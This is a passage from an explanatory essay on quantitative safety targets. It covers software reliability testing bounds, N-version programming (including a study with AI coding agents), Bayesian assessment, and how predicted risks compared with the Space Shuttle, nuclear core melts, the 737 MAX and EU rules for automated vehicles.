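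Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, and calculated how long testers would wait on average for the first failure. The wait would be 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, and 114 years with ten thousand copies running side by side.

They also considered whether engineers could shorten testing by extrapolating. As programmers fix bugs, the failure rate usually falls along a fairly regular curve, and a reliability growth model extends that curve beyond the data. In one program they examined, the failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight-control program handling ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted curve, reaching that would take 23 fixes, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the twenty-third bug.

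Testing finds frequent bugs first. The remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated time between failures by a factor of less than four. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

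This problem applies mainly to software that controls something continuously. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers can state its reliability as a probability of failure per demand. To show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, they need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is a lot of work but would not take centuries. Butler and Finelli calculated that even their ultra-high reliability requirement would take only 1.3 years to test for a program that received one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second.

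Computing has also become cheaper since 1993. A hundred thousand simulators, each running at ten times real speed, would accumulate 3 × 10⁹ hours in 125 days. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they acknowledged that much more extensive testing had become feasible. But other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator never produces the situation that would crash the airplane, more simulated hours will not reduce that chance.

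### How little prior belief helps

Assessors know something about a flight-control program before it is tested. Its developers may have decades of experience, and inspectors may have checked every line. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test (the prior), then uses the results to update those probabilities.

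Littlewood and Strigini began with an assessor who has almost no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without failure, this assessor's probability that the program will survive another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t + t₀)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of a billion.

They then asked what the assessor would have to believe beforehand to reach a demanding conclusion from a short test. The requirement was an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test was again 1,000 hours without failure. Before any testing, one prior that works gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises that to 50%. Another prior they tried gives 49.9% before the test. In both cases, the assessor has to be almost as confident before the test as after it.

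The usual proposed source of a strong prior is the development process. Littlewood and Strigini modeled a process that had produced n ultra-reliable programs in n attempts. An assessor with no other information should give the next program a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being ultra-reliable, which is 92% after ten successes in ten attempts. This figure is generous because it assumes that the next project is like the earlier ones and that somebody knows all ten programs were ultra-reliable, which would have taken billions of hours to establish.

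Mathematical proof is another possible source of evidence. If engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, they don't need to estimate how often it fails to do so. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that proof will be practical only for systems designed with proof in mind. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and they don't show whether the specification was right. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false, which an assessor would need to know.

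### Why independent versions fail together

Hardware engineers get very low failure probabilities by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed doing the same for software with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer.

In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given input and handles one input a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if all three always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and the probability is 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, more than 300,000 times higher.

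Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote the missile program without discussing it. Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 gave correct answers more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on about 127 tests if the versions had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

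Some of the students had misunderstood the same piece of geometry. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its results. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when they form an angle of 180°, not only when the angle is zero.

Versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Say 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand overall. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because both are at risk on the same hard inputs.

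The experiment used students and one fairly short program, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the method never works, only that its reliability may be lower than independence predicts. Supporters of the method argued that better development practice would make common mistakes rarer. That may well be true, but it would not justify a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli imagined three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and share a failure once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no shared failure. They might then assume independence and calculate a risk of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true figure is over 300 times higher. Experiments can reveal shared failures in versions of ordinary reliability, but they cannot establish that extremely reliable versions fail independently.

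In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Of these, 27 had no failures in a million cases. The programs still failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language or the company that made the agent did not remove the shared failures.

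Ron and colleagues still see their results as good news for N-version programming, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program caused more than half of the failures behind the first average, and a vote easily overrules it. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure. So voting protects well against one bad version, but the results do not justify multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

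Aircraft rules depend on a similar judgment. Under ARP4754, if a catastrophe would require errors in two independent functions, a manufacturer may develop both to level B instead of developing one to level A. The manufacturer must make a good argument that the functions are independent, and having separate teams develop them is not enough to show this.

### Two conclusions from the same mathematics

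Both sides of the dispute accept most of this. Defenders of the aviation approach conclude that a numerical requirement would be empty. Littlewood and Strigini, who did much of the mathematics, think it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers set them for other risks. In 1993 they summarized the aviation position as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove it had been achieved, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later conceded that some people had called this a caricature.

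They argue that passengers don't care whether a part wore out or a programmer made a mistake. If society needs catastrophic conditions to be rarer than one in a billion hours, design errors have to count toward that limit too. Leaving them out makes the calculation tractable, but the result then measures only part of the airplane's safety. If nobody can show that the software is good enough, regulators could require a system that depends less on it, or admit that they are accepting an unknown risk for the sake of the benefits.

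British nuclear regulators took the first course. According to Littlewood and Strigini, their guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers had worked. An operator who needed a lower figure had to add a separate safety system. That cap roughly matches what 30,000 tests can support. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one for a later British reactor design needed 10⁻⁹, which is 100 times stricter. No single program could meet either figure under the cap, so the designers would have to combine systems and rely heavily on the argument that those systems fail independently.

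A widely used industrial standard, IEC 61508, does attach numbers to functions that rely on software. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for functions such as shutting down an overheating boiler. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing needed, under the 3/T rule, to show that a function just meets each level.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation | Failure-free running needed | Failure probability per demand, occasional operation | Failure-free demands needed |
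|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

Engineers calculate random hardware failures against the target, but for software they mainly follow a list of recommended techniques that grows stricter with each level. In practice, then, the standard is closer to DO-178C than the table suggests, even though the table seems to refute the claim that nobody can set a failure rate where software is involved. One of the recommended techniques is statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends it at SIL 4 while recognizing that such high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

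Software that follows the SIL 3 techniques may not fail at a SIL 3 rate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on what they could claim. They found little hard evidence that the prescribed practices made success more likely. The same criticism applies to DO-178C, whose level A testing is very expensive. The levels are plausibly in the right order, since it would be odd if more checking produced worse software, but nobody has measured how much their failure rates differ.

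Littlewood and Strigini also described respected practitioners who reject both positions. These engineers are dissatisfied with current certification and want better practices, but they think assigning probabilities to design errors wastes money and encourages self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini replied that someone has to decide which practices are better, and "better" presumably means fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequency. This is a good argument for collecting failure data across many projects, but a much weaker one for making each manufacturer produce a number for each program.

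### Betting on perfection

Good development practice aims to remove every dangerous fault, so it may be more natural to ask how likely it is that none remain. Littlewood and Strigini call this likelihood the probability of perfection, and it offers a way around the 3/T bound.

If a catastrophic condition has a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 60,000 hours has a 94% chance of never experiencing it. A regulator who is 94% sure that the software contains no fault capable of causing the condition has at least as much assurance that it will never occur. The regulator doesn't have to claim any failure rate, and 94% is a degree of confidence that people can discuss sensibly.

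Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this idea. An ordinary Bayesian assessor has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can really justify. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then find the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst prediction.

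For example, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the software is free of dangerous faults and assumes nothing about its failure rate if it isn't. The fleet flies half its planned hours without a failure. Under the most pessimistic prior, the remaining 10% is all on a failure rate at which about 0.7 failures would be expected by now. That rate is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that there could plausibly have been no failures yet. Even then, the chance of getting through the second half without a failure is at least 97.4%, compared with 97.0% for a known rate of 10⁻⁹. An assessor with almost no prior opinion could claim only 50%.

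So a modest belief about perfection, combined with experience in service, can give assurance that a strong belief about failure rates, combined with a short test, could not. But the 90% belief in perfection needs evidence, and by the earlier formula that would take eight fault-free programs out of eight from a comparable process. The people on the first flights also get no benefit from the record that their flights create. Before the fleet has flown, the guarantee for its whole life is only 90%, which is worse than the goal.

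Researchers have tried to address the second difficulty by deploying a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with little exposure and expands as failure-free experience accumulates. In some cases, according to the same literature, no feasible amount of road testing would demonstrate the desired reliability. The results also depend on the statistical model. Salako and Muhammad treat each demand as independent of the last, and report earlier work in which small departures from that assumption made a significant difference. After a software update, it is also unclear how much of the old record still counts.

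These methods have not changed the basis of aircraft certification, where DO-178C still assigns no failure rate to software.

### Machine-learning components in aircraft

Machine learning creates a problem for development assurance itself. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that tests have exercised that code. A neural network that finds runways in camera images has no line of code for recognizing a runway. Its behavior depends on millions of numbers set by training, and processing a single image may run every statement in the program. A manufacturer could therefore meet the coverage objective for level A and learn almost nothing about whether the network works.

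EASA calls its response learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and control the training process. They must also estimate how much worse the network might perform on new data. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a formal version. The FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes starting with less critical uses, and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service.

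Unlike most conventional software, a trained network usually has an error rate that engineers can measure, so the objection that there is nothing to count doesn't apply. The 3/T bound still applies, however. If the runway detector makes no dangerous error on a million independent images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is three per million images, or about one error every nine hours at ten images a second. To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way, the manufacturer would need around 10¹⁴ independent images, and successive frames from one landing are too similar to count as independent.

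A more realistic design would add other protection, such as a conventional program that compares the network's output with satellite navigation and warns the pilots to abandon the landing if the two disagree. The network might then need to be right only 999 times in 1,000, and about 3,000 independent, error-free landings could show that. The rest of the safety argument would depend on how often the program misses an error, especially in the conditions where the network is most likely to make one.

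## How calculated probabilities have compared with experience

Hard limits and order-of-magnitude goals both assume that a calculated probability is at least roughly right. Nobody can check that for a new airplane, but the Space Shuttle, commercial reactors and airliners now have long records that can be compared with engineers' predictions.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killed everyone aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such an accident was on any one flight. Their estimates, which he reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers had been right,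 NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one, and the chance of losing two in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million.

NASA officials have given other estimates. One, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, said the agency's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. Another told reporters in 2017 that engineers had calculated between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000 for the first flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA review clears SpaceX crew capsule for first astronaut mission* (2020).

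| Source of the estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers' calculation for the first flight | 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| Contractor's study just after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
| Partial risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA in hindsight, for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
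| NASA in hindsight, for the last flights | 1 in 90 |
| Actual losses | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

Feynman estimated the main engines' probability of failure mainly from their record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 failures in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess gives a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting the problems engineers already knew about. The manufacturer's engineers put the total probability at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300 and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000.

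*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) produced the hindsight figures by applying NASA's end-of-program risk model, which included the lessons of both accidents, to the Shuttle as it had been on earlier flights. The calculated risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had identified what was driving it. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents, and ended almost ten times lower. Along the way, it rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, because more foam broke off and struck the Shuttle.

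These figures are calculations too. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), which reproduces a newspaper report of the study, puts the chance of a loss at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If that was right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may have overcorrected.

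Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used the same model to estimate what a competent risk assessment could have found at the time. They removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents and recalculated. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted. So if the true risk was 1 in 10, good analysts would have estimated about 1 in 50, because they didn't appreciate what hot gas leaking past a rubber seal, or foam hitting a wing, could do. The remaining factor of 2,000, between 1 in 50 and the managers' 1 in 100,000, can't be blamed on probabilistic risk assessment, because NASA had largely avoided using it.

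Other rockets show a similar pattern. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total risk on early flights was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, which reused a design whose early failures engineers had already corrected. Where unknown risks dominated, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights.

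### A threshold, a goal and 1 in 270

NASA later set targets that allow for early surprises. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes two levels of risk to the crew. The safety threshold is the highest risk NASA will tolerate on the first flights. The safety goal is the lower risk it expects after years of experience, and the program must keep improving until it reaches that level. The program must also make the vehicle as safe as reasonably practicable, whatever the calculated risk, a duty similar to Britain's ALARP.

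Both levels refer to the actual risk, including scenarios nobody has thought of. Dezfuli and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting a margin for unknown risks from the threshold before comparing a calculated risk with it. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 150. For a new vehicle developed under the conditions of the early Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues would assume unknown risks four times as large as the known ones, so the calculated risk could be no higher than 1 in 750. For a cautious development like Delta's, the limit would be 1 in 300.

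The threshold really was 1 in 150 for the capsules that Boeing and SpaceX built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, but the companies' contracts set a stricter figure of 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that people within NASA planned to judge the capsules in four different ways. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018) sets them out:

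| Who was judging | Highest acceptable risk of losing crew | Model of orbital debris | Credit for inspecting the capsule in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes |
| Program office | 1 in 270 | Old | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | No |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No |

The differences mattered because debris had the largest effect on the result, and the new model made every limit harder to meet. A capsule could fail the contract's limit and pass the agency's, or the reverse. NASA officials also disagreed about what the number was for. The program manager considered it a design tool, but under a 2011 memo, a breach of the threshold would trigger a review of whether to terminate the program.

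According to GAO, NASA documented that Boeing met its contract requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. Shortly before SpaceX's first flight with astronauts, a NASA spokesman gave the risk as 1 in 276. That figure included credit for inspections in orbit, which the contracting officer had planned to exclude. It was also for a flight of one to four months, while the requirement assumed 210 days of exposure to debris. If unknown risks were only as large as the known ones, the total would have been 1 in 138, worse than the agency's threshold.

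SpaceX's capsule has since flown astronauts routinely without losing any, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight, a vehicle would have an 82% chance of completing 20 flights safely.

Boeing's capsule, Starliner, has a worse record. Its first test flight, which carried no crew, was cut short in December 2019, four months after NASA recorded the requirement as met. On its first flight with astronauts, in 2024, thruster failures left it temporarily unable to control its position and orientation as it approached the station. Starliner recovered and docked, but NASA brought the crew home on another spacecraft. In 2026, NASA classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category. According to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), the classification was based on about $200 million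 in costs and what could have happened if Starliner had failed to dock, and did not mean that the flight was equivalent to the Shuttle disasters.

One near miss cannot refute a figure of 1 in 270. But the investigators blamed gaps in hardware qualification testing, poor leadership and a damaged working culture. A list of component failure rates would not reveal most of these problems. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that Starliner will not carry a crew before 2028 because it needs more safety redesigns.

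### Core melts

For commercial reactors, the benchmark prediction comes from the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full modern PRA, which put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). The observed rate was therefore about four times the predicted rate, though the ratio depends on what one counts.

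| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each accident once | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Each melted core (Fukushima had three) | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 times |
| Each accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 times |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
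| Only accidents from causes the study had modeled | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

Several of these rows are reasonable. The prediction was for American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different, so one can leave it out. Strictly, one should then also leave out the operating years of similar Soviet reactors, which would raise the rate a little. The prediction was also per reactor, which favors counting Fukushima's three cores separately, but one tsunami disabled them all, so they are not independent evidence about how often reactors fail. Some critics also count partial melts in early and experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, but then the total operating time should include all such reactors.

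The last row comes from Benjamin and colleagues, who classify only Fukushima as a known risk. They point out that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked the instruments to understand what was happening, and that the study had not allowed for this. Chernobyl's operators took actions that no risk analysis at the time covered. On this reading, the study was nearly right about the scenarios it included.

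That seems to judge the predictions too favorably. Fukushima's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 meters, far above the plant's defenses, but had not acted on the result. Engineers knew a tsunami could cut off a reactor's power, but they greatly underestimated how likely one that large was. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge the other view and reply that a single accident cannot show whether the estimate was wrong or the event was merely rare.

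If the study's prediction of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was correct, 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.75 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. With over 400 reactors in operation, the world has since added roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another core melt, and the chance of at least three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about 8%. The record suggests that the study's estimate was too low, probably by less than a factor of ten, but three accidents are too few to determine the error much more precisely. The observed rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per year is also close to the 10⁻⁴ that NRC staff use as a benchmark for core damage frequency. That agreement does little to support a new plant's claim of 10⁻⁷, because the record is far shorter than ten million reactor-years.

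### The 737 MAX

The probability calculation for Boeing's 737 MAX may have been accurate, but the airplane was still unsafe. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the airplane was pitching up too steeply. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the airplane crashed into the sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

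The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the safety assessment in 2019 and found that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight, which allows a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour instead of 10⁻⁹. Boeing based the classification on simulator tests in which the tail surface moved by itself and the pilots countered it. The tests did not include the faulty sensor that would cause this in service, so the pilots did not face the other effects of a false reading: a vibrating control column that warned of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude were unreliable.

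When regulators grounded the MAX, the fleet had flown roughly one to two million hours, and false readings had triggered MCAS on three known flights. That is about two per million hours, well within the limit for a major condition. Pilots lost control on two of the three flights. On the other, the day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew landed the same airplane. For the resulting crashes to be as rare as 10⁻⁹ per hour, pilots would have had to lose control in no more than about one case in 2,000.

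Indonesia's accident investigators similarly concluded in their final report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing's assumptions about the pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. They found that these assumptions had made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. The single-failure rule did not prevent this because it covers only failures that lead to catastrophe, and engineers who expect pilots to cope with a failure do not classify its result as catastrophic.

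Boeing had received some warning. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Boeing later raised the most MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees without changing the classification.

The committee also published a much more accurate calculation, which FAA analysts made a few weeks after the first crash. They estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. They could start from an accident that had happened, instead of working out from first principles whether one could. The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

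### Airliners as a whole

The guidance behind the one-in-a-billion goal allowed for one serious accident caused by an airplane's own systems in every ten million flight hours. Engineers on the mailing list where Koopman discussed the goal estimated that the world's airliners take six to ten years to fly a billion hours. If they take ten years, they fly 100 million hours a year, and the guidance would allow ten such accidents annually. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted an average of about five fatal accidents a year from 2020 to 2024, from all causes. Even if the airplanes' systems had caused all of them, that would be about half the number the guidance allowed.

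This is reassuring about airplanes, but it is weaker evidence about the calculations. The total could be low because most failure conditions are far rarer than the goal requires, because an airplane has fewer than a hundred of them, or because the single-failure rule protects against mistakes in the estimates. Koopman thinks the goal may be 10 to 100 times too permissive for modern fleets if the aim is for a condition never to occur on any airplane of a type. He also recalls that Concorde's designers aimed at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and says "that is pretty much how things turned out". That can't be true of the airplane as a whole, because the small Concorde fleet flew for less than half a million hours and one of the airplanes crashed in 2000 after debris on the runway burst a tire.

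The accidents caused by systems tend to involve a wrong assumption. Before the Lauda Air crash of 1991, Boeing had demonstrated that pilots could control a 767 with a thrust reverser open, but only at low speed with the engine at idle. The reverser on the Lauda flight opened at high power during the climb. As with MCAS, the engineers had misjudged how the failure would affect the airplane.

### Where risk assessments found real weaknesses

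A risk assessment can be useful even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Analysts who compare scenarios within one model make many of the same errors in each, so the ranking of the risks can be more reliable than their estimated sizes. The *Reactor Safety Study* found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, a stuck valve let coolant escape at Three Mile Island, and the operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. Later studies identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important risk, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to survive one for a time.

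The disputed 1-in-270 figure also led to better hardware. GAO found that both companies added shielding to their capsules because debris dominated the calculation. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes NASA managers using the Shuttle's risk model to help decide on upgrades, flight readiness and whether to fly a mission to the Hubble telescope. These decisions depended at least partly on comparing options, and an error that affects all the options equally does not change the comparison.

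But a ranking covers only the scenarios analysts have listed, and it can mislead if they badly underestimate the risk of one of them. For most of the Shuttle's life, a model could have ranked dozens of hazards sensibly and still put falling foam near the bottom.

### What each kind of error does to a target

Errors in component failure rates are the easiest to deal with. They are often within a factor of ten, operators who keep good records will find them, and either a margin or a regulator's judgment can allow for them.

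Omitted scenarios are harder to deal with because they nearly always make the calculated risk too low. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that in a new system, unknown and underappreciated risks are commonly four or five times as large as the known ones. Allowing for them would mean requiring a calculated risk below the goal, but the FAA tolerates one up to three times above it for catastrophic conditions. This may not matter much for a familiar design, since earlier airplanes have already exposed most of the surprises. Benjamin and colleagues would drop the margin for unknown risks after 125 flights if the risk had leveled off. For a new kind of machine, a goal that can be slightly exceeded needs to be paired with some other protection against the risks the calculation omits.

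A hard limit could include a margin for the gap between calculated and actual risk, but someone has to choose its size. Benjamin and colleagues base theirs on how new the technology is, schedule pressure, how hierarchical the management is, and whether safety comes before cost. Those are sensible factors, but it is hard to imagine a regulator legally requiring a company to meet a limit five times stricter because of schedule pressure. A uniform margin would be easier to enforce, but it would be too large for rockets like Delta and too small for ones like the early Soyuz. Neither kind of margin would remove the incentive to adjust the analysis to meet the target.

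Wrong assumptions about people, or about the effects of a failure, can make any target ineffective. Changing 10⁻⁵ from a goal into a hard limit would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the airplane met it. A verbal criterion would not have helped either, since nobody asks whether a condition is "extremely improbable" after classifying it as major. The useful safeguard is to test the assumption before classifying the failure, with ordinary pilots and all the alarms that the real failure would set off.

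Standards written in words have one advantage once a system is in service. The FAA can reject a calculated probability that experience contradicts, so a single accident can outweigh a fault tree. However, people can reinterpret words to fit a bad experience. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes how NASA ranked the Shuttle's possible failures by the severity of their worst outcome and seldom by their likelihood. Feynman found that the standards for approving a flight had gradually become less strict. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, which the designers had never intended. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because one seal had eroded only a third of the way to the depth at which it failed in a test. They also argued that the Shuttle had flown with the same problem before and come back. Calculating the risk would at least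 have shown how weak that argument was, because 24 safe flights can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight.

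## Automated vehicles: a number or a standard in words

A large fleet of driverless taxis makes more trips in an hour than the 135 flights the Space Shuttle made in thirty years, so the fleet's crash record can test a safety claim much sooner. Lawmakers have already had to decide how safe these vehicles must be. The European Union suggests a number, while Britain and the United Nations describe a human driver whom the vehicle must match.

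### A figure in a footnote

The EU approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that operate within a predefined area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must ensure that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable" safety risks to its occupants and other road users. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The binding standard is therefore in words, but it relies on a quantity people can measure, the risk of manual driving.

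A footnote in EU Regulation 2022/1426 states that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" as a criterion for bringing these vehicles to market. The figure isn't binding, because a manufacturer may use another measure if it can still show that there is no unreasonable risk. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's guidance, calls the figure "merely one example" and would also accept qualitative criteria. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and it remains in force.

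The figure covers the whole vehicle and anyone who dies in a crash involving it. Aviation's goal of one in a billion is a hundred times lower, but it applies to a single failure condition. Regulators derived that goal from a total of one accident caused by the airplane's systems in every ten million hours, which matches the vehicle figure, although one airplane accident can kill hundreds of people.

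Manufacturers who want a better criterion can derive one from a similar service with human drivers. Under the guidance, they would compare a robotaxi with a taxi, and an automated shuttle with a bus. The data have to be suitable. When the regulation was in draft, ETSC, a European road-safety group, warned that judging a parking system by decades-old national figures could make safety worse. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, has calculated reference accident rates for automated transport from the national accident database.

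The regulation also contains rules that ignore probability. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hid the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow down by at least 20 km/h before impact. When another car cuts in and the automated vehicle is closing on it at 60 km/h (16.7 meters per second), the vehicle must avoid the collision if it has more than 1.64 seconds. The rule assumes 0.1 seconds to begin braking, 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force, and a deceleration of 6 m/s²:

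16.7 ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + (0.3 ÷ 2) = 1.64 seconds

A manufacturer can't excuse a failure here by saying that such pedestrians or drivers are rare. It may depart from the listed parameters if it documents its assumptions and supports them with data from the road.

### From hours to miles

At an assumed average speed of 40 mph, ten million hours is 400 million miles, so the European figure allows one death per 400 million miles. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, or one per 83 million. Britain's rate is about 0.5 per 100 million miles. At that speed, the European figure is nearly five times stricter than the American average and twice as strict as the British one.

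The result depends heavily on the speed, because a slow vehicle covers less distance in each hour of exposure.

| Average speed | One death allowed per | Deaths per 100 million miles | How much stricter than the US average |
|---|---|---|---|
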